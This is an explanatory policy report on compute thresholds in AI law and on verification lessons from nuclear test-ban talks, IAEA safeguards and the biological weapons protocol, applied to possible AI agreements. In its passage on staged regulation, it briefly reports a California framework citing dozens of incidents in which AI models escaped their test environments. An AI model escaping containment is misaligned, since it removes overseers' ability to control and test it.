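Developers measure training compute in operations, such as single additions and multiplications. One way to estimate the total is to count roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a piece of text) the model trains on. By this estimate, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

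The other way is to calculate the total from the hardware. If 20,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 60 days, the total is about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

Rule-makers also have to decide which computation counts. California's law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the computation a developer uses for the project, because developers could evade a narrower definition, for example by using one model to write the training text for another and counting only the second model's training.

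Two legal thresholds are now in force:

- In the European Union, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and this brings extra duties, as *Beyond Training* (2026) explains. European officials gained the power to demand access to such models on August 2, 2026, with an evaluation unit of 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.
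- California's law, known as SB 53, covers developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. The National Law Review notes that its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenues above $500 million.

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The 400-billion-parameter model above would cross the European threshold but not California's.

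Both thresholds trigger duties to assess and report risks rather than cap training, so they determine who has to answer a regulator's questions. Compute works well for this purpose. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, compares a compute threshold to those in tax and securities law, because a company's own staff can tell when they cross it. They can also tell before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

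The number is a much weaker measure of danger. A model trained only on biological data may be dangerous at a size that would be harmless in a chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, therefore set a reporting threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one.

### How a threshold loses its meaning

Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose that the compute needed halves every year and that a law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A dangerous capability that needs 8 × 10²⁶ operations today is well above the threshold, but after three years it would need only 10²⁶ and the law would no longer cover it. To restore the original eightfold margin, legislators would have to cut the threshold to 1.25 × 10²⁵.

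If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a safety margin of *m* lasts log *m* / log *r* years. Estimates of *r* vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at about 1.6 when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about 3 from the falling prices of openly available models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that *r* is between 2 and 50. The highest of these estimates, about 60, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

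| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Fall over three years | An eightfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 4× | 4.4 years |
| 2× | Illustration | 8× | 3 years |
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 27× | 1.9 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 1,000× | 11 months |
| 60× | MIRI | 216,000× | 6 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits the equation *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *C* is a model's capability score, *F* is its training compute, *b* reflects the quality of its algorithms and data, and the logarithm is natural. If *b* rises by *d* in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of e^(*d*/*k*). MIRI's method instead tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least training compute. That is closer to what a regulator needs to know, since a compute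 threshold will miss that model first. But the trend for each level is based on only a handful of models, and the overall estimate depends on subjective weights.

All the methods suffer from poor data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and there is too little public information to measure gains made after the main training run. Efficiency gains may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. By Epoch AI's account, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds for large models, developers with small clusters gain less than the average figures suggest, and a treaty that capped training runs would also keep its own threshold useful for longer. This is encouraging for people designing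 such rules, but the inference extrapolates from experiments far smaller than any frontier model.

A designer should plan for Epoch AI's whole range. Even its lower end, a factor of 2 a year, produces the eightfold loss in the illustration.

The largest training runs are growing about fivefold each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models. A law meant to cover only the leading developers has to raise its threshold, while a law meant to catch a particular dangerous capability has to lower it. California's statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, directs officials to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier". But its legislators also recognised, in a finding included in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models behind the frontier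 may one day pose catastrophic risks.

Developers can also raise a model's capability after training by using more compute each time someone runs it. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts and the user can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, with no additional training compute. Longer chains of reasoning can have a similar effect. *Beyond Training* compared existing threshold rules and found none that based duties on the compute used to run a model.

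In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Fine-tuning an existing model also typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in its original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A rule can count the compute behind the original model too, but somebody who distils a rival's model may not know how much that was.

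Distributed training makes operations harder to detect without reducing their number. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in separate places could together carry out a large run. Inspectors might then have to watch fairly small data centres, which are more common than large ones.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is fair for a treaty under which everything below the threshold counts as safe, but too harsh for a threshold that only decides which companies must report, since a regulator can then test their models.

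The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models, such as companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or compute. Such a rule would still cover a rich company that switched to distillation or heavy computation at the time of use. It would miss a small group that could do something dangerous cheaply, so it works best alongside a rule on models.

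### Collingridge's dilemma

Compute thresholds become outdated quickly, and every rule on a new technology faces some version of this problem. The British scholar David Collingridge described it in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and users depend on the technology and resist control. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Regulating too early may entrench bad policy, but waiting too long leaves people exposed.

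Parson finds the dilemma real but often manageable. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they made manufacturers cut emissions, but they caught up because scientists understood the pollutants and the harm accumulated slowly. Nuclear power and aviation carry risks that are harder to calculate, but a small number of expert organisations run them and can build in several layers of protection.

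Control was slower and more contentious when the harm arose in a way nobody had suspected, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that common refrigerants could destroy the ozone layer. Parson also expects difficulty controlling loosely defined technologies, among which he includes AI. One name covers many activities, so a rule can easily restrict the wrong ones.

One response to the dilemma is to take reversible steps, such as a temporary limit that officials can lift as they learn more. The 1974 pause on DNA experiments worked like this. But a rule is often easier to reverse than the spread of a technology. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) argues that keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading may be much easier than destroying them afterwards. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that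 thousands of people have downloaded. Early limits should therefore apply first to steps that nobody can undo, even if the evidence of harm is weak.

Another reply is to regulate in stages. SB 53 began mainly with disclosure, so that evidence about the risks could inform later rules. About a year after it passed, state officials recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and authority to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Starting with disclosure therefore did not limit the state to disclosure, but the stricter measures are still only recommendations. Collingridge's warning concerns the next step, when legislators have to impose them on a larger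 industry. A staged rule is safer if the stricter stage is already law and takes effect after a defined event, such as a failed safety test.

California and the European Union differ in who may update a threshold. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only advise the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change them by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). In the European Union, the Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, unless Parliament or the member states object.

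If a change takes 18 months from review to enforcement, the compute needed for a given capability falls about fivefold in that time when *r* is 3, and about 32-fold when *r* is 10. Parson favours giving technical bodies more power to adjust rules, and admits that this takes decisions away from elected bodies. A legislature could limit this transfer of power by fixing the threshold's purpose and a range of permitted values, and letting an agency set the threshold within that range.

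Even promptly lowering a compute threshold works only for a time, and each cut brings in more developers who pose no danger and more sites for inspectors to watch. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An agreement that relies on compute therefore needs a second target ready before that happens, such as tested capabilities or the companies' conduct.

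## Deciding how much certainty is enough and how much access it takes

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to stop testing nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about how many inspections a year the Soviet Union should allow on its territory. Moscow would accept up to three, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that each number was a government's political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not a figure from a technical expert.

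The inspections mattered only for underground tests. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris, and a test at sea sends sound waves a long way. Distant observers can detect a deep underground test only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. When experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958, they had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*.

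The experts accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, while an earthquake first moves it down at some stations. Background noise hides that first movement when the signal is weak. Seismographs could therefore detect many events that nobody could identify, and the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some of them.

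Estimates of the number of such events varied enormously. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like a 5-kiloton explosion. By August 1962 the American estimate for the Soviet Union had fallen to between 10 and 15 unidentified events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number Romney had estimated was close to zero.

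American experts also overestimated the explosive yield that each seismic magnitude represented. They used the formula *m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*, where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. This formula gives a yield of about 19 kilotons for a magnitude of 4.75. Later data from the main Soviet test site gave *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, which puts the yield at only 2.5 kilotons for the same magnitude. Seismographs could therefore detect Soviet tests nearly eight times smaller than the Americans had thought.

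Deliberate evasion was harder to rule out. The physicist Albert Latter calculated in 1959 that setting off a bomb inside a huge cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. An expert panel put the factor closer to ten. Digging such a cavity also proved difficult. American engineers planned a $3.2 million cavity for a test of just 0.1 kilotons, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction.

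Both governments shifted their positions on the number of inspections during the talks, but not enough to reach agreement. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), written in December 1962, described a cut in the American demand from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten. The demand fell to seven by February, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. Khrushchev often said that more than three would amount to spying, and in July 1963 he withdrew his offer of even three, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

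The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says this removed the need for inspections. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side could watch the other from outside. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 tests underground.

By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, when the two sides were still four inspections apart on a complete test ban. Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have supported a complete ban even if the negotiators had agreed on the number of inspections.

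### Effective verification

American officials later called the standard they wanted "effective verification", a phrase usually linked with Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan. Verification is effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit.

This standard requires a government to decide how large a violation has to be before it matters, how soon it must learn of one, and what it would then do. Inspectors don't have to prove that nobody has cheated at all.

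People can disagree about significance even when they accept the same measurements. In 1962 Nitze led a panel that assessed a proposed test-ban monitoring system. The panel estimated that the system could detect explosions down to 1.5 to 3 kilotons in tuff, a volcanic rock, but only down to 10 to 20 kilotons in loose sediment. Nitze thought that smaller tests would still let the Soviet Union study most of the important principles of weapons development. Someone who cared mainly about very large bombs could have accepted the same figures and judged the system good enough.

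Opponents of an agreement can also exploit the word "significant". Someone can always imagine a violation that inspectors would miss, and Daley warns that whoever treats every imagined evasion as proof of failure gains a political advantage. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, lists avoiding worst-case planning among the nuclear lessons for AI. The best protection is probably to write down how large a violation must be detected, how quickly and with what probability, before anyone knows which answer favours them.

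### The IAEA's numbers

The IAEA has decided how much certainty is enough for nuclear material. Its task is to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" in good time, and its *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) gives a figure for each part of that task.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, which would first need further enrichment, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

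The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it has already built the necessary workshops and tested everything else. The timeliness goal is how quickly the agency aims to detect a diversion.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
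| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Finally, the agency chooses a detection probability, the chance that inspection reveals a diversion of a given size if one has occurred. The glossary gives 90% as "high" and 20% as "low". The agency usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, because its staff have to investigate every discrepancy.

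These goals are looser for states where the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The IAEA's revised glossary (2022) describes a growing emphasis on judging each state as a whole.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are much too high and should be cut by a factor of about eight. He cites estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a highly skilled state could make a 1-kiloton bomb from 1 kilogram of plutonium. Even a state with little skill could, by these estimates, make a 20-kiloton bomb from 6 kilograms, roughly the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

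Cochran accepts the estimate that metal can be made into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. In 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. The goal of one month puzzles him, because a state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish bomb parts about three weeks before the next one. A month is also too short for diplomacy, since the agency's staff have to write a report and its board has to take the matter to the UN Security Council. According to Cochran, inspections were less frequent than even these goals required, because the agency lacked money and member states resisted.

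Measurement errors add to the problem at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. A small plant processing 80 tonnes of fuel a year, with 1% plutonium in the fuel, would handle about 800 kilograms of plutonium. Cochran reports that the accounts at such plants typically fail to balance by 0.5 to 1% of the plutonium processed, which in this case is 4 to 8 kilograms a year, or up to one significant quantity. A plant ten times larger could lose a significant quantity in about a month without an unusual discrepancy in its accounts.

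The advisers who proposed the original figures in 1977 called them provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not requirements. That explains why the figures are rough, but it doesn't answer Cochran's objection. The agency's own conversion time for plutonium metal is shorter than the one-month goal, so the goal fails Nitze's test. But because the agency published its numbers, an outsider could find the gap and calculate its exact size.

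### How many checks are enough

Inspectors rarely measure every item in a store, so a detection probability tells them how many to check. Suppose a state declares *N* containers of plutonium and has secretly emptied or falsified *r* of them. If inspectors check *n* containers at random, and a check always exposes a false one, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(*N* − *r*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

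C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* containers from *N*, and C(*N* − *r*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose only genuine ones. The fraction is therefore the chance that the inspectors miss every false container. With 100 containers, five of them false, the results are:

| Containers checked | Chance of finding a false one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 37 | 91% |
| 45 | 95% |
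| 59 | 99% |
| 96 | 100% |

Checking 20 containers gives inspectors a 95% chance of detecting a violation, which is enough to make a state worry about being caught. Raising that chance to 99% takes another 14 checks, and reaching certainty takes 37 more after that. If inspectors must open nearly every container to be certain, the state has to let them see nearly everything.

The dispute over significant quantities greatly affects the chance of detection. Suppose each container holds 1.6 kilograms. A state that needs 8 kilograms has to empty five, and inspectors who check 20 containers have a 68% chance of catching it. If Cochran is right that 1 kilogram can be enough, the state needs to empty only one. Inspectors who check 20 containers then have a 20% chance of catching it, and they would have to open 90 to reach the agency's "high" level.

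The formula also helps explain the 1963 dispute. Suppose seismographs recorded 12 unidentified events in the Soviet Union in a year, and inspectors could visit only some of them.

| Secret tests among the 12 events | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 58% |
| Three | 62% | 95% |

Real inspectors would have done better than those in the table, because they would have gone to the most suspicious events first. But the table helps explain the governments' dispute. Even seven inspections were few if a single secret test would have been militarily significant, while three might have been enough to deter a secret programme that needed many tests to be useful.

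Repeated checks can make up for small samples, but slowly. A 20% chance of detection each month gives a 93% chance over a year, if the falsified containers stay in place and each month's sample is independent. Detection would take five months on average, while a state with plutonium metal needs about ten days to turn it into weapon components.

These figures hold only if checking a false container always exposes it. If each check exposes a false container only half the time, 20 checks have about a 41% chance of success instead of 68%. The formula also doesn't cover containers that the state left off its list, no matter how many of the listed ones inspectors open.

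### Why access can prevent an agreement

States could remove the fear of cheating on arms control agreements by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that states seldom do this because inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also see how to attack the country they are inspecting. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) finds this transparency-security trade-off in every agreement with monitoring, though its severity varies.

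In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. A secret programme has a chance λ of succeeding in each period, and if it doesn't succeed, the monitors detect it with probability τ. The programme costs *k* per period, and success is worth *G*. A state that cheats also loses its share of the deal, worth at most *S*, once the cheating comes to light. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, a deal can deter cheating only if

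(λ + τ(1 − λ)) *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the chance that the cheating comes to light, through success or detection, multiplied by what the cheater then loses. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Suppose *S* = 10, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, monitors need a detection probability of at least 44%. If a more skilled state has a 15% chance, they need about 76%.

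That is the minimum monitoring needed to reassure the monitoring state. But the inspected state can safely allow only so much, because past some limit its rival would rather use what the inspectors have learned than keep the deal. If monitoring reaches that limit at a detection probability of 60%, an agreement is possible for the first programme in the example but not for the second.

In the model, states can always reach a deal if inspections reveal nothing of military value beyond whether a state is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. Distrust alone therefore can't explain why states keep arming, since enough inspection would overcome it. The obstacle is that inspectors also learn other militarily useful information.

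How many unrelated secrets inspectors learn depends on what is near the thing they are checking. They would learn few at a nuclear plant, but to verify a ban on turning bomb material into weapons, they might have to search many military bases. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb.

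Their best evidence comes from Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors tried to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam himself. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the danger. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

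Between the world wars, governments limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor construction. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so checking limits on air forces would have required inspectors inside the factories. British officials refused such inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few war supplies Britain had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

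In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty let American inspectors watch a single Soviet missile factory, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. By then, Soviet leaders had also decided that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken the country.

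The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. This is the weakest of the three cases, because Washington was already trying to remove Saddam and might have found another reason to invade. The missile case is more convincing because the negotiators reached agreement after changing the inspection rules, although relations between the two governments were also improving at the time.

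Some states don't want a deal on any terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides have to be seriously open to an agreement before the problem of espionage arises. Greater danger also doesn't reliably persuade states to accept closer inspection. AMC Insights (2026) finds that oversight in past arms agreements rises only partly with risk, and suggests that AI rules should add more compliance measures before adding more intrusive ones.

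### Showing compliance without showing everything

One remedy is to send inspectors who work for neither side and report only whether a state has complied. But the inspected state has to believe that its rival hasn't infiltrated the inspectorate, and that is hard to promise after what happened in Iraq.

Another is managed access, in which the inspected state lets inspectors in but controls what they see. The state may cover equipment, turn off computers, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of searching all of them. In return, it must settle their questions some other way. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows this, and so does the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Kennedy offered Khrushchev something similar in 1962, when he said the United States would accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors travelled to a site.

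Managed access works best when secrets can be hidden from inspectors without also hiding violations. A cloth over a control panel can protect the panel's design and is too small to hide a missile. In a biology laboratory, however, the cloth might cover the forbidden work itself. Covering equipment would also have done little for Saddam Hussein, because the layout of his palaces was itself a secret.

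Inspectors can also use an instrument instead of looking themselves. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how inspectors under the 1987 treaty measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage.

An information barrier is a sealed box containing a radiation detector and a simple computer. The computer compares the radiation from an object with agreed values, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and the box shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together.

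But each side has reason to distrust the box. The inspected state fears that it records secrets, and the inspectors fear that someone has rigged it to show green. Whoever last handled the box in private could have tampered with it. One answer is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose which to use and which to take apart. They can't take apart the one that measured a warhead, because it may still hold secret data.

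In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to check a warhead without ever recording its secret design. Neutrons pass through the warhead onto a set of detectors. The inspected state has already loaded each detector with an agreed total minus the count expected from a genuine warhead. If the total is 1,000 and 300 neutrons should reach a detector, the state starts it at 700. A genuine warhead brings every detector to 1,000, apart from random variation, so the inspectors learn nothing about its design. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through instead of 300, that detector reads 1,150.

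The state might try to load the detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, inspectors compare the object with a warhead they already believe to be genuine, and choose at random which set of detectors goes with which. A state that prepared one set for the fake has a 1 in 2 chance of being caught in each round, so its chance of escaping detection through five rounds is 1 in 32.

Researchers have demonstrated the principle on arrangements of metal cubes. A real inspection would still need a first warhead that everyone accepts as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors pick from a deployed missile. Inspectors could also confirm that 100 objects are warheads without learning whether the state has hidden ten more.

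### The biological weapons protocol

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add inspections, which the treaty lacked. The draft required states to declare certain laboratories and factories. International staff would visit some of them at random, and members could ask for an investigation if they suspected a violation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no amendment could make it acceptable.

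Washington objected that the visits would be too weak to catch a determined violator and would still put defence research and company secrets at risk. Together, these objections amount to Coe and Vaynman's worst case, in which assurance requires more access than a state can safely give.

The technology makes that judgement plausible. Vaccine makers use much of the same equipment as a weapons programme, so inspectors would have to ask what a factory was growing and how. Drug companies want to keep that information from their competitors. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive research. Inspectors who found the model might have taken it for a violation, and explaining it would have revealed what the United States was preparing to defend against.

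European governments supported the protocol because they applied a lower standard. They thought declarations and visits would make a secret programme riskier and give other states grounds to ask questions, though they did not expect visits to prove that a country had no weapons. The Americans had a strong case by Nitze's standard, because a small, quickly hidden programme could be militarily significant. But rejecting the draft left the convention with no routine inspections, and weak inspections might have been better than none if the secrets had been easier to protect.

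The United States was one obstacle to the protocol, and Daley also mentions disputes over export controls, which some developing countries wanted relaxed. Because the protocol never took effect, nobody knows how many violations it would have found or how many secrets it would have exposed.

### Whether better detection could make agreement on AI harder

Daley argues that AI could make this trade-off worse. His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of compute. Inspectors would need data on chips, networks and workloads. The data centres they inspect may also serve intelligence agencies and companies, so the data could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

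AI tools would help inspectors find an undeclared run in that data, along with anything else it reveals. Daley expects a cycle in which the inspected state, fearing what its rival could infer, provides less data. The rival then becomes less certain and asks for more access, its domestic critics demand a higher standard of proof, and the fear of spying grows. A state also has to worry about what future systems could extract from the records it hands over today, since they can be stored.

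Better inspection tools increase the total exposure of secrets only if the amount revealed by each data centre's records grows by a larger factor than the number of centres inspected shrinks. Suppose inspectors now need records from 50 centres, and each set reveals one unit of secret information, for a total of 50. Better tools might need records from only 20 centres. Total exposure would then rise to 60 if each set revealed three units, but fall to 40 if each revealed two.

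Daley measures neither quantity, so his warning is plausible but not established. Past improvements in detection often had the opposite effect. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the 1972 missile limits possible without inspections, and better seismographs likewise reduced the need for inspectors at test sites. Both technologies worked from outside the country, whereas Daley's argument is strongest for data that a state has to hand over. But even outside observation reveals more when analysts can combine it with data on power use, hiring and published research.

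Harack (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. Cryptographic checks on AI chips, for instance, aim to confirm how a chip was used without revealing the work it did. Daley accepts that such methods can limit what a single check reveals, but warns that the results of repeated checks may still show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The amount of detail therefore matters, because one yes or no each month gives a rival very little to analyse compared with an hourly log of chip use.

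Daley's proposed remedy, "filterability", is to design monitoring so that the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else, and so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a government determined to spy. Negotiators can partly test it before signing an agreement by giving the proposed data to two teams of experts, one looking for hidden training runs and the other trying to extract secrets. Seismologists from many countries spent two decades on similar joint tests, without the search for secrets, before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley thinks work on AI will have to move in much shorter cycles, because each test shows only what the data reveals with the tools available at the time.

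## Checking what is declared and finding what is hidden

Inspectors usually start from a declaration, a party's own account of what it holds or does. They have to check that the declaration is true and look for undeclared activity, meaning covered activity that the party left out. They can check a declaration almost perfectly and still miss a hidden programme.

Opening every container on a state's list can't reveal one that the state left off, so inspectors have to search for undeclared containers as well as measure the declared ones.

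### Nuclear material accounting

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps accounts of its material much as a shop keeps accounts of its stock. At the end of each period, usually a year, the staff measure everything in the plant and calculate

unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A store that opened the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, received 100 and shipped 80 should hold 520. If the staff find only 517, the unexplained difference is 3 kilograms. Somebody may have taken some plutonium, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. IAEA inspectors audit the records and take their own measurements, in case the operator has made the numbers up.

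This works well for a store full of cans, which inspectors can count. It works much less well for a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Nobody can measure the plutonium in used fuel precisely until the fuel has dissolved. After that, the plutonium flows through tanks and pipes, sticks to surfaces, and leaves in small amounts with the waste.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, uses Japan's Rokkasho plant as an example. The plant was designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. It would handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, or 1,000 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. The typical measurement error of about 1% would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

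Inspectors have to decide how large a difference will set off an investigation. If nothing is missing, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, the difference will exceed 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kilograms, in 5% of years. Setting the alarm at that level keeps false alarms to 5%. For the alarm to go off 95% of the time, the real loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level. The smallest loss that the accounts reliably catch is therefore

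(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg.

| Plutonium missing | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

The alarm is barely more likely to go off when a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing than when none is. Marvin Miller of MIT reached a similar result for Rokkasho in 1990, with a figure of 246 kilograms. The IAEA once used this formula to set a relaxed goal for large plants. According to Lyman, it has since dropped that goal and kept the official goal of one significant quantity, which accounting alone can't meet.

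Measuring more often helps. In one month the plant would handle about 667 kilograms, and a 1% measurement error on that is 6.7 kilograms, so monthly accounts would reliably show a sudden loss of about 22 kilograms. A patient thief could take less than that each month. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the accounts for the whole year would show a total loss of about 76 kilograms. But if the error comes from one badly calibrated tank, it repeats every month and the figure goes back up to 263 kilograms.

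At a factory in Tokai, Japan, that made reactor fuel from plutonium, powder stuck to the inside of the equipment, and by 1994 about 69 kilograms of plutonium was unaccounted for. Instruments could measure the trapped powder only to within about 15%, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity and asked the operator to cut the equipment open. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. By November 1996, less than 10 kilograms was unaccounted for.

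A leak at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant was an unplanned test of its plutonium accounting. A pipe released liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities, and nobody was trying to hide it. The plant's accountants noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and staff needed another month to confirm the cause. Even so, the accountants detected a problem before the safety instruments, several of which weren't working.

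Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, and instruments may have improved since 2005. But even if the measurement error were halved, the smallest loss that the accounts could reliably reveal would still be about 130 kilograms.

### Seals, cameras and process monitoring

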